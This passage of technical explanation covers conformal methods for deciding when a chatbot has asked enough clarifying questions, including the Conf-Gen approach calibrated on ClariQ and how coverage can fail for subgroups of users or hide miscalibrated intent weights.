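
*Conf-Gen* (2026) uses conformal methods to decide when a chatbot has asked enough clarifying questions. A language model rates how ambiguous the request still is, and calibration on ClariQ, a dataset of questions and clarifications, sets the rating at which the chatbot may answer. A higher guaranteed probability requires the chatbot to ask more questions. The guarantee concerns only whether the final wording is ambiguous, so a chatbot could meet it and still misread a clear request.

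A coverage guarantee for the opening list also doesn't apply separately to the users who give a particular answer. The list of A, B and D covers 80% of people who send the customer-file request. It covers everyone who says "no" to deleting whole rows but only 64% of those who say "yes", because the rest mean C. The assistant is most likely to act after such an answer, so a developer should measure coverage at that point too.

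Coverage does not correct the weights inside the list. A list with all four intents covers every user, whether A has a weight of 0.35 or 0.60. With the overconfident weights, the assistant still acts too soon after a "yes" about rows, as in the earlier example. The cut-off can add to the problem if the assistant applies it before asking anything. At 0.92 it removes C, whose weight was already too low, so a later answer that could have confirmed C can no longer raise its weight. It is safer to use the conformal set to decide which options to show the user, and to keep the unlikely intents in the calculation.
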